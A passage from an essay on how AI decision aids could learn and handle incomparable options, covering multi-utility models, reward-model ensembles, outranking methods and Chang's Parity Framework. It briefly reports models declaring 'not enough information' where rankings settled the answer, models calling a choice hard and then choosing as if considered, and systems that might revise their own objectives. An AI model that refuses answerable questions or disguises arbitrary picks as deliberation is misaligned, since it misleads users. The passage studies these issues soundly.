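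To fix this, they let the person answer that two options are incomparable, and they have the assistant learn several utility functions instead of one. One action then *dominates* another only if it is better on the utilities taken together, in one of two senses they define. The table compares their results for the two versions of the game.

| Person | Assistant | Deferring, with one utility | Deferring, with several utilities |
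|---|---|---|---|
| rational | certain | as good as the best alternative | never dominated |
| rational | uncertain | always optimal | never dominated |
| makes errors | certain | never optimal | always dominated |
| makes errors | uncertain | depends on the case | depends on the case |

A rational person with gaps in her ranking belongs in the top two rows, but forced choices make her look as though she belongs in the bottom two. Letting her report a gap moves her back to the top two.

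"Never dominated" is a weaker guarantee than "always optimal", though Benavoli and colleagues call the two sets of results essentially equivalent. They assume that the person keeps what she has unless the proposal is better, so if the assistant defers, the clarinettist refuses the legal contract and gets 9 for meaning and 3 for security. If the assistant accepts for her, she gets 4 and 8.5. Neither result dominates the other, so the model allows the assistant to accept without asking. The remedy removes a bad reason for overriding her, but the assistant still needs a rule requiring it to ask. Benavoli and colleagues expect it to defer more often in practice, because several utilities are harder to estimate than one and the assistant will be less certain of them.

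### Learning from "I cannot compare these"

An assistant can learn several utilities from suitable answers. In one of Benavoli and colleagues' examples, a simulated person has two utilities and may select more than one option from a menu. Offered one option that scores 9.1 on the first utility and 8.88 on the second, and another that scores 9.47 and 3.05, she selects both because each scores higher on one utility. From 100 such choices among 60 options, a statistical model learned two utilities that would lead to the same choices. It could not recover the original numbers, since any rescaling that preserves the order of the options on each utility fits equally well.

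Drago and colleagues extend the Bradley–Terry formula to four answers: the person may prefer the first option, prefer the second, be indifferent, or find the two incomparable. Each answer has a score, and the higher its score, the more likely she is to give it. If the first option leads by *a* on one good and by *b* on another, where a negative number means that it is behind, the scores are

- (*a* + *b*)/2 for preferring the first option, and minus that for preferring the second
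- α, a constant, for indifference
- γ|*a* − *b*|/√2 + β for incomparability.

The number γ controls how easily a conflict between the goods leads to the answer "incomparable". Law and the clarinet both lead busking by a total of 2.5 points, so preferring either to busking has a score of 1.25. But law is far behind busking in meaning and far ahead in security, while the clarinet is only slightly behind in meaning. If γ is about 0.14 and β is zero, "incomparable" has a score of 1.35 for law and busking and 0.35 for the clarinet and busking. The model then predicts that she will find law and busking incomparable but prefer the clarinet to busking, which matches her ranking. With two goods, these settings make "incomparable" more likely than either preference exactly when some weights from 0.4 to 0.6 put one option ahead and others put the other ahead. A system could therefore learn the width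 of her range of weights by estimating γ from her answers.

The extra answer makes learning harder. In the usual method, the measure of how badly a set of scores fits the data is convex, like a bowl with a single lowest point, so a computer can find the best fit by moving downhill. Drago and colleagues prove that no model that handles all four answers sensibly has this property when there are two or more goods. If a person says that law and the clarinet are incomparable, law may be 5 points ahead on the first good and 5 behind on the second, or the reverse. Both explanations fit her answer, but their average makes the options equal on both goods, which predicts indifference. A computer moving downhill can therefore settle on a poor explanation. Drago and colleagues also assume that the designer knows how many goods matter, because finding the smallest number that explains a person's answers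 is computationally intractable in general.

Wang doubts that "incommensurable" would be a useful answer option. People would have to distinguish it from indifference and from uncertainty. He thinks this takes rigorous conceptual work that most annotators could not do, and that a small group of experts would not represent everyone else. However, a person's indecision may be informative even if she cannot diagnose it. In simulations, *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) finds that reports of conflict and indifference can substantially speed up learning, and so can a single "undecided" answer covering both. When the simulated people had to settle their indecision in ways the system did not expect, such as at random or by a fixed bias, accuracy fell sharply on some measures and modestly on others. Nielsen and Rigotti's subjects also used "I don't know" differently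 from "indifferent", without any training in philosophy. Annotators could therefore report that they are undecided, and the system could ask further questions to find out why.

### Representing a gap

The system also needs a way to store what it learns. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise alignment researchers for representing a person's preferences by a single reward or utility function, which assumes that all her values can be traded off against one another. Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country with material security but no political freedom. She may have a preferential gap between the two, which a single number for each option cannot express.

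A reward can be a list of numbers, one for each value. A conditional preference network stores statements about one feature at a time, such as a preference for more secure work when everything else is equal, and leaves options unranked when these statements do not determine a ranking. An interval-valued utility gives each option a lowest and a highest value, but intervals can lose information. As the weight varies from 0.4 to 0.6, law scores between 5.6 and 6.4, and law with the raise scores between 5.8 and 6.7. Because these intervals overlap, a system that infers a preference only when one interval lies wholly above the other will conclude that the person cannot rank the two legal careers, even though law with the raise scores higher at every weight.

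Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also propose modelling a decision in stages. A person first evaluates the options by each of her values, then combines these evaluations as far as she can, leaving some pairs unranked, and finally decides what to do. A system could then treat her choice of career as the output of the last stage, without assuming that she had ranked every option at the stage before.

Wang argues that current AI agents cannot tell when options are incommensurable, which he calls the *Identification Problem*. Agents that pursue several objectives usually combine them into a weighted sum or find the Pareto front, the set of options that the Pareto rule permits. A weighted sum is a single utility function, so it cannot represent incommensurability. The Pareto rule treats incommensurable options the same way as ties and many clear preferences, so the Pareto front cannot identify them either.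 For example, a bundle of three apples and four oranges and a bundle of one apple and seven oranges may both be on the front, whether a shopper is indifferent between them or finds them incommensurable.

An agent's hesitation is also a poor guide to whether two options compare. Engineers can measure hesitation by how evenly the agent spreads its probability over the available actions, but an even split would also appear if the options were equally good or if the agent lacked information about them.

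Wang thinks this matters even if everyone agrees about ethics. A panel of experts could be certain that no exact exchange rate between efficiency and fairness is correct, and could agree that a particular choice is therefore hard. An agent with fixed weights would still rank one option as better, misrepresenting their shared judgment. The problem comes from how designers use the scores, so they can solve it without giving up optimisation. Wang's solution uses several weighted sums, which together can represent a gap in the ranking that no single sum can.

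### Reward models that must agree

Wang proposes giving an agent several reward models that differ slightly in their weights. Each model represents one permissible way to balance the objectives, an idea he bases on Hájek and Rabinowicz's permissible orderings. If all the models score the same option highest, the agent prefers it. If they all score the options equally, the agent is indifferent, and if they disagree, the choice is hard. A majority is not enough to establish a preference, although engineers often combine the outputs of several models by voting.

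The career example needs only two reward models, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6 on meaning:

| Pair | Model at 0.4 | Model at 0.6 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| L+ and L | L+ by 0.3 | L+ by 0.2 | prefers L+ |
| L and C | L by 1.0 | C by 1.0 | gap |
| L+ and C | L+ by 1.3 | C by 0.8 | gap |
| C and B | C by 1.6 | C by 0.9 | prefers C |
| L and B | L by 2.6 | B by 0.1 | gap |

The raise improves law but does not make it better than the clarinet, so the agent passes the small-improvement test. Two models are enough to compare any pair of options, but on a longer menu they can miss an option that is best only at a weight between the two models' weights. Music teaching would be such an option if its security score were 5.8.

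Wang did not test the idea. One difficulty is that the agent would hardly ever report indifference, because two models with different weights both score two careers equally only if the careers match in both meaning and security. Designers could count small differences as ties, but busking leads law by only 0.1 in the second model. If that lead counted as a tie, the agent might conclude that the person prefers law, rather than that the two careers do not compare.

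The disagreement between models must also come from the person's values. If engineers train several reward models on the same forced choices, the models may differ because the data are sparse or because training involves chance. This would show that the system is uncertain about her values, not that her values leave the options unranked. Wang draws this distinction when he contrasts his proposal with *robust optimisation*, which assumes that one set of weights is correct but unknown. The range of weights has to come from the person, and a mistake about it changes which options the system treats as unranked. With weights of 0.45 and 0.55, for instance, the two models would agree that law is better than busking.

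### Testing with small improvements

A system can use the small-improvement argument to ask questions that help distinguish indifference from a gap in a person's ranking. Suppose she declines to rank law and the clarinet. The system can then ask her to choose between the clarinet and law with the raise. If she was indifferent before, she should now choose law. If she still cannot choose, her ranking probably has a gap.

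The system should try improving each option in turn, because a small improvement to one may settle the choice when a small improvement to the other does not. Suppose someone can't rank law against busking, but prefers law with a raise to busking. A system that tried only the raise would wrongly conclude that she had been indifferent between the two. If it instead made busking slightly more secure, she would still be unable to choose, which would show that she had not been indifferent.

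People may also fail to respond to an improvement because they do not notice it. Benavoli and colleagues describe someone with a single utility function who cannot tell two options apart when their utilities are too close. She might call law and the clarinet incomparable, and a small raise would not change her answer. They distinguish this inability to tell close options apart from true incomparability, which requires more than one utility function.

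A series of raises and pay cuts can help to distinguish incomparability from limited discernment. The system could keep law's meaning score at 4 and vary its security score until the person states a preference. With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, she cannot rank law against the clarinet for any security score between about 6.3 and 10.5, or against music teaching for any score between about 7.3 and 9.3. The first range is twice as wide because the clarinet's lead over law in meaning is twice as large as music teaching's. If she had one utility function and a fixed limit of discernment, the two ranges would be equally wide. The test is not conclusive, because people may find it harder to discern differences between careers that are less alike.

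Ignorance creates the same pattern. Someone who does not know what a lawyer's working day is like may be unable to rank law and the clarinet, and adding half a point of security will not help her choose. The system can give her the missing facts and ask again, as Nielsen and Rigotti did when they told subjects the probabilities in a gamble. Some facts relevant to a career choice will not be known for decades, so a person's indecision about careers may always be partly due to ignorance.

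If the person has to choose every time, the system must look for the same evidence in how often she chooses each option. In the example with varying weights, the raise increases her chance of choosing law over the clarinet from 50% to 68%. If law and the clarinet had been tied, and her choices were equally random for every pair, she would choose law with the raise over the clarinet as often as she chooses it over law without the raise, which is almost always. Detecting this difference takes many repeated choices, and people may remember their earlier answers or change their minds.

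### Do language models recognise gaps?

A language model asked about a difficult career choice can readily say that it is hard and explain what favours each side. Wang does not regard this as identifying a gap in a ranking, because the model is predicting text and not weighing objectives of its own. For someone seeking advice, it may matter more whether the model correctly describes her ranking, including which options she does not rank against each other.

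In *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026) gave four models (GPT-5.2, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Claude-4.5-Sonnet and the open model OSS-120B) a ranking and asked questions that the ranking either settled or left open. In one task, the models had to compare bundles of items using a ranking of the single items. If someone ranks four items a, b, c and d from best to worst, her ranking does not settle whether she prefers a and d together or b and c together, because the first bundle has both the best item and the worst.

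On almost every such pair, all four models chose the bundle with the best single item, even when that bundle had one item and the other had 20. They seldom mentioned that this was an assumption. The models did hardly any better when the researchers also counted answers that stated their assumption as correct.

In another task, the models received a list of comparisons and had to work out whether a chain of them connected two items. When there was no chain, Claude and Gemini tended to reject the list as faulty or to use makeshift rules, such as counting how many comparisons each item wins. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B often stopped searching too early and declared items incomparable when a chain did connect them. A model that often calls items incomparable may therefore just be missing preferences that the list implies.

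Giving the models an explicit option to answer that there was not enough information helped Gemini recognise open questions, but it led Claude to choose that option even when the ranking determined the answer. A test of whether a model recognises gaps in a ranking should therefore include pairs that do have an answer.

These questions test how models handle missing information rather than conflicts between values, and newer models may do better. Bao and colleagues come closer to testing value conflicts. In their pilot set of 91 invented prompts, objectives conflict, stakeholders disagree or important information is missing. Only 13.7% of 364 responses from four models recognised the difficulty and handled it appropriately. The prompts cover much more than incomparable options, so this figure does not measure how often models overlook incomparability.

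Forcing language models to choose can also hide structure in their own answers. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) studies repeated choices by seven open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public. The models had to choose which of two cities has more people, which of two atoms has the longer half-life, which of two jokes is better, and which group a runaway car should hit. No single utility function, however noisy, could explain the cycles in their choices, even after the researchers controlled for the wording and order of the questions. A statistical model with several orderings predicted new choices better than the Bradley–Terry formula did. We would expect the same pattern from someone who weighs the options differently each time they are forced to choose. But questions about populations and half-lives have correct answers, so a language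 model could also switch between orderings because it lacks the facts.

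## Which rule an AI decision aid should follow

A decision aid that learns a person does not rank law with the raise against the clarinet must still tell her something or act. Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, distinguishes technology that helps people decide from technology that decides for them. A career app might help by reporting how often people with a similar psychological profile succeed as lawyers and as graphic designers, and let the user weigh the two careers. Algorithms already decide for people when they select the news people read and determine whether they qualify for a mortgage.

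We can call these two roles *adviser* and *delegate*. An adviser can return several options because the person makes the final choice. A delegate has to choose for the person, and doing nothing is also a choice.

### Seven outputs compared

Four tests help to compare what an aid might return: whether it ever returns an option that the person would reject for another on the menu, whether it adds a ranking she does not have, whether it leaves her a usable number of options, and whether it stays safe when she asks for more advice. The second column of the table shows how many options each output leaves when all five careers are available.

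| Output | Result | Includes an option she would reject? | Adds a ranking? | Safe over repeated advice, with no record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score, weight 0.5 | L+ | no | yes | yes, if the weight stays fixed |
| Pareto front | L+, C, M, B | yes, B | no | no |
| Maximal set | L+, C, M | no | no | no |
| Best at some weight | L+, C | no | no | no |
| Good enough, levels 4 and 5 | L, L+, M | yes, L | yes | no |
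| Status quo, if she has C | C | no | no, but it favours C | no loss, but it can miss a gain |
| Halt and ask | a question | no | no | depends on her answers |

An aid that uses a single score never recommends something she would reject, because an option that comes first at an acceptable weight is always maximal. But it presents L+ as better than the clarinet when her values do not rank it higher. It is also safe only while the weight stays the same. If the aid re-estimates her weight before each session and gets 0.55 and then 0.45, it will first advise her to leave L+ for the clarinet (6.3 against 6.03), and later to leave the clarinet for law without the raise (6.2 against 5.7).

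The good-enough shortlist also adds a ranking, though less obviously. It includes both legal careers and excludes the clarinet, although she has not ranked law against the clarinet, and it treats the two legal careers as equals.

An aid that stops and asks whenever no option is optimal avoids both faults, but it would stop on 21 of the 26 menus of two or more options that the five careers form. Only the other five menus contain an optimal option. The aid could make its questions easier by removing two options, busking and law without the raise, before it asks about the full list.

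### Advice given more than once

Suppose the person has L+ when an orchestra offers her a job. An aid that returns the maximal set lists both careers, and she chooses the clarinet. A year later a law firm offers her a post without the raise. The aid compares this post only with the clarinet and lists both, and she chooses law. Neither list contained an option worse than the other, yet by following the advice she has moved from L+ to C to L and lost the raise. A delegate that tossed a fair coin at each step would end up at L one time in four.

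An aid can prevent this by recording, after the first session, that she gave up L+ when she could have kept it. When the second offer arrives, the aid excludes L because it is worse than L+, and returns only the clarinet. She could still move to music teaching, or back to L+ if somebody offered it again. This applies the memory rule from the money-pump argument, including its exception for options that chance has removed.

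The record also has to allow for changes in her values. If she now has a child and gives meaning a weight between 0.3 and 0.45, law without the raise beats the clarinet at every acceptable weight. The aid should then recommend the law post, even though she once had something better. If it is unclear whether her values have changed, the aid can list the law post with a warning that she gave up a better version of it. She might then ask the firm to match her old pay.

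An assistant that begins each conversation afresh cannot give that warning unless she supplies the history herself. If the assistant keeps the history, a company may hold a list of jobs she turned down, which she may not want. The history also covers only past choices, so the aid has to ask what other offers she expects to avoid missing a gain, such as moving from L to L+ by way of the clarinet.

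### Outranking methods

Analysts had methods that could report two options as incomparable long before anyone proposed that AI do so. Bernard Roy developed the first ELECTRE method in the 1960s, and Jean-Pierre Brans introduced PROMETHEE in 1982. Both are *outranking methods*, which compare options in pairs and assess how strong the case is for putting one ahead of the other.

In a basic version of ELECTRE, one option outranks another when the goods on which it does at least as well carry enough of the total weight and it does not fall too far behind on any other good. Two options are indifferent if each outranks the other, and incomparable if neither does.

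Suppose meaning and security each have a weight of 0.5, and an option needs a total weight of 0.6 to outrank another. L+ is at least as good as L on both goods, so its total is 1 and it outranks L. L matches L+ only on meaning, so its total is 0.5 and it doesn't outrank L+. L+ and the clarinet are each better on one good, so each has a total of 0.5 and they are incomparable. The same is true of L and the clarinet, so this method passes the small-improvement test.

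The second check matters when the weights are unequal. If meaning had a weight of 0.6, the clarinet would have enough support to outrank L+. But it trails L+ by 5.5 points on security, so a limit of 5 points would prevent this and leave the two incomparable.

With equal weights, this version also leaves the clarinet and busking incomparable, since busking is slightly ahead on meaning. Later versions let the analyst ignore small differences. If the analyst ignores leads of up to 0.5 in meaning, the clarinet outranks busking, and the careers that nothing outranks are L+, C and M, the same as the maximal set. But ignoring a lead of 0.5 in security as well would leave the two legal careers tied, so the raise would no longer count.

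PROMETHEE I works from totals. It converts each lead into a strength of preference, then adds up how strongly an option beats the others and how strongly the others beat it. If strength grows in proportion to the lead and the goods have equal weights, we can simply add the points:

| Career | Total lead over the other four | Total deficit to the other four |
|---|---|---|
| L | 15.4 | 13.5 |
| L+ | 17.4 | 13.0 |
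| C | 15.5 | 13.6 |
| M | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| B | 14.5 | 25.1 |

One career ranks above another if it does at least as well on both totals and better on one. If each is better on one total, they are incomparable. L+ therefore ranks above the clarinet but is incomparable with music teaching, which has a smaller lead but also a smaller deficit. A companion method, PROMETHEE II, subtracts the deficit from the lead, which always gives a complete ranking. Here that ranking matches the one from a single score at a weight of 0.5.

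These results do not match the gaps in the person's ranking. She cannot rank L+ against the clarinet, but PROMETHEE I ranks them, and she prefers music teaching to busking, but it classifies them as incomparable. With only two options, the method can never find them incomparable, because each option's strengths are the other's weaknesses. It would treat L and the clarinet as tied if they were the only options, and a raise would then put law first. In PROMETHEE I, "incomparable" describes how an option's strengths and weaknesses are spread across the menu. Outranking methods are a good precedent for giving users a partial ranking, but a designer who borrows one should check that the person cannot rank the pairs it labels incomparable.

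### Chang's Parity Framework

Chang wants the machine to recognise hard choices and pass them to a person. The usual outputs are that one option is better, that the other is, or that they are equal. Her Parity Framework adds a fourth, that the choice is hard. When the system reports a hard choice, it waits for the person, who can then commit to something about one option. The system uses that commitment in later choices.

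Cheng, in *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, summarises a February 2025 talk in which Chang rejected the shortcut of letting a machine predict what a person would commit to. On Chang's view, the commitment itself makes the option more valuable, so a machine that acts on a prediction is following values the person does not yet have. Someone who doubts that commitments create value can still object to the shortcut, because correctly guessing what a person would choose does not give them the chance to choose it.

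In Cherwell's *Ruth Chang*, a February 2026 interview in an Oxford student newspaper, the interviewer suggests that a system that forces a ranking would decide badly only in hard cases, which are the minority. Chang answers with the example of parents who steer a child towards medicine, a particular marriage or a particular city. None of these need be a bad choice, but someone who always followed such advice would live the life her parents wanted. The reply is convincing for careers and marriages, but it gives a decision aid much less reason to interrupt someone choosing between two routes to work.

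A team at Oxford has been trying to build the framework. According to *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law, Chang leads the project with the roboticist Nick Hawes, and its members include Sian Gooding of Google DeepMind and the logician Kit Fine. A UK government research grant for AI safety supports one year of work with simplified "toy" models. The main test case is recruitment. When two candidates present a hard choice, the system flags it. The hiring committee then decides what matters most, and its decision changes how the algorithm treats later candidates. The team is also prototyping an app for personal choices, which would identify whether a choice is hard, take the user through the values at stake and invite her to commit. The Faculty's account describes plans and prototypes, but neither it nor the later interview reports any test results.

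Suppose the person in the career example commits to meaning and chooses the clarinet over L+, and the aid then narrows her acceptable weights to between 0.53 and 0.6. The clarinet now beats all four other careers, which protects her from later drifting into law without the raise. But the new range also puts music teaching above law, a pair she may never have considered. The aid should ask how far her commitment extends before it changes the weights. If she drifted into music without committing to anything, the aid has no new weights to use and can protect her only by keeping a record of what she gave up.

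### Can the machine settle a hard choice itself?

Wang accepts that machines should often be able to recognise hard choices, but he denies that they should always hand those choices back to people. A car that returned every hard choice to its driver would defeat the purpose of automated driving and could cause accidents. He expects similar problems in algorithmic trading, military systems and some kinds of healthcare, where choices come too often or too fast for people to handle.

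The machine can then only pick arbitrarily or *resolve* the choice, which for Wang means deliberating until it forms a preference. People do this by moderating their desires and reordering their priorities. Wang argues that no known technology lets an AI system change its objectives in a comparable way, and he calls this the *Resolution Problem*. Some systems do adjust their own reward models, but only under procedures that human designers have set for human purposes. Randomising or using a single weighted score selects an option without solving the problem.

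Wang is undecided about whether anyone should try to solve this problem. A system that can revise its objectives might revise them in dangerous directions, and its decisions would be harder to explain. But he also thinks that tossing a coin breaks the link between an agent's internal states and what it does. If we ever want to hold AI agents accountable for hard choices, which he admits is a big "if", the agents would have to resolve those choices.

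The Resolution Problem matters less for a decision aid than for an agent choosing how to live its own life. Suppose the aid could deliberate until it preferred the clarinet. The person's own ranking would still have a gap, and she would have no more reason to follow the aid's new preference than to follow a coin toss. If the aid instead picks arbitrarily, the people who decided which options it could pick from, and how it would pick, can still be held responsible for those decisions.

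Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, concludes more strictly that AI cannot and should not resolve some choices. Machine learning needs an objective function, which reduces everything good and bad about an outcome to one number, and no single number can represent options that are on a par. His main example is a hiring algorithm that has to be fair to men and women. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues showed that three attractive fairness conditions generally cannot all hold at once. One requires the algorithm's probability estimates to be equally accurate for both groups, and the other two require its average scores to be balanced between them. Goodman concludes that these conceptions of fairness are on a par, and that only people can commit to one of them for the machine to apply.

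Because the conditions conflict, at least one has to be given up. But one might matter more than the others in a particular job or legal setting, so the conflict doesn't show that they are on a par. Goodman's argument about objective functions applies only to systems that use a single score, not to those that compare several. His case for leaving the choice of standard to people is stronger, because they can choose a standard once and have the machine apply it many times.

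It is not obvious who those people should be. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) extends Chang's idea to choices that affect several groups, and argues that developers should look for hard choices early and use feedback to settle them rather than decide on everyone's behalf. Laitinen and Sahlgren, in *Incommensurability, Incomparability, and Robotic Choices*, doubt that designers could commit for other people. They compare a designer to someone who tries to make a committee's decision before it meets. For a robot programmed always to choose P over R, that choice would not be hard, but a choice between P and an improved R still could be. The person who committed to meaning would have the same problem, because with weights from 0.53 to 0.6 there would again be a gap between the clarinet and a legal career with a security score of 9.

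Laitinen and Sahlgren consider a delivery robot that stops and phones its user. This works, but the robot is then less autonomous than its makers intended. They suggest that a robot might instead treat all the options in a hard choice as good enough, flip a coin and carry on. Chang would object that the way two options on a par compare never justifies a coin flip, though lack of time can. Many of a robot's choices are rushed enough for that exception to apply.

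### What an adviser should return

An AI decision aid has reason to list the whole maximal set, because hiding an option may do real harm and listing one too many does little. Levi's rule, which permits only options that are best at some weight, would drop music teaching, and rightly so if the scores are accurate. But a user who values balance may have described herself badly to the aid, and she can correct the mistake only if she sees the option. The aid can list music teaching with a note that it doesn't come first at any weight she has accepted.

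Levi's rule becomes more attractive when the maximal set is too long to read. It also shows the person what her choice depends on. L+ comes first if the weight on meaning is below 0.524, and the clarinet comes first if it is above, so the adviser can ask whether the clarinet's 5 extra points of meaning are worth 5.5 points of security to her. She may find that question easier than "law or music?", and her answer might allow her to rank the two. The order of the list should vary, because a person who picks between options she hasn't ranked may favour whatever comes first.

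The other outputs suit narrower circumstances. The Pareto front is useful at the start, when the aid has a list of the goods she cares about but not the weights she gives them. A good-enough level helps when it reflects a real need, such as the income that covers her rent, and the aid applies it after removing worse options. A single score is reasonable when she asks for one suggestion, provided the aid shows her which weight it used and what would change the result. The status-quo rule is most defensible when she can stay where she is for now without losing much and expects to learn more.

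An adviser that halts at "this is a hard choice" serves the user poorly. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a test of whether AI assistants support human agency, includes a prompt from a woman with early breast cancer who begs the assistant to choose her treatment. A lumpectomy with radiation has a 98% five-year survival rate and a 15% risk of recurrence. A mastectomy has a 97% survival rate and a 4% risk of recurrence, but a longer recovery and a greater effect on her self-image and marriage. Her oncologist and therapist disagree, and if she does not book within four days, she will have to wait another two months.

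The test belongs to a category called "Defer Important Decisions", so the assistant is supposed to leave the choice with her. It can still point out that missing the deadline may be worse than either treatment, and that survival is nearly the same with both. The decision seems to depend on how she weighs the lower risk of recurrence against the effects on her body, her marriage and the mother she cares for, and the assistant can help her raise that question with her oncologist before the deadline. If it called the choice hard and then named a treatment, that would be worse than saying nothing or making a plain recommendation, because it would make an arbitrary pick look considered. Language models may be prone to this. Harvard Kennedy School's *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity* reports that leading models describe feeling conflicted about difficult ethical trade-offs and then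 choose decisively.

### What a delegate should do

A delegate should halt and ask when the choice is important, hard to reverse and slow enough for an answer to arrive. Accepting a career on someone's behalf meets all three conditions. If the delegate cannot reach her, it should usually keep the status quo, since leaving an orchestra is harder to undo than letting an offer lapse. The status-quo rule is better justified here than for people choosing for themselves, because it stops the delegate from making a change she has not authorised. The rule does not help a self-driving car, which cannot safely carry on as before while it waits.

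There is a strong case for using a single weighted score for frequent small choices. Suppose a delegate arranges a freelance musician's bookings, and the gains and losses add up over the year. On Monday it uses a weight of 0.6 on meaning and gives up 1.4 points of security for 1 point of meaning. On Tuesday it uses 0.4 and gives up 1 point of meaning for 0.7 points of security. Each trade is an improvement at the weight used that day, but together they leave her with the same meaning and 0.7 points less security. A delegate that kept to one weight would never make both trades. The musician should choose or approve that weight, and the delegate should treat it as a policy for handling her bookings, not as a discovery about her values.

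Picking at random works better for isolated choices with low stakes, or where two people have claims to the same thing and a lottery is fair. The delegate should pick from the options that are best at some weight, because using the maximal set would sometimes lead it to choose music teaching, which at every acceptable weight does worse than the average result of a coin toss between L+ and the clarinet. If the person has given it only preferences and gaps, with no scores, the maximal set is the best it can use. In both cases it needs the record of earlier choices more than an adviser does, because nobody may notice if it trades the clarinet for law without the raise.

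A good-enough rule suits a delegate that has to search. A delegate looking for a flat must often accept or refuse one before it sees the next, so it can take the first that meets the person's minimum standards, as long as it has not already found a better one that is still available. The Pareto front is the least suitable rule for a delegate. It can be used to discard options that are worse on every count, but a delegate that acts on any option that remains may make a poor choice, such as busking for a clarinettist.
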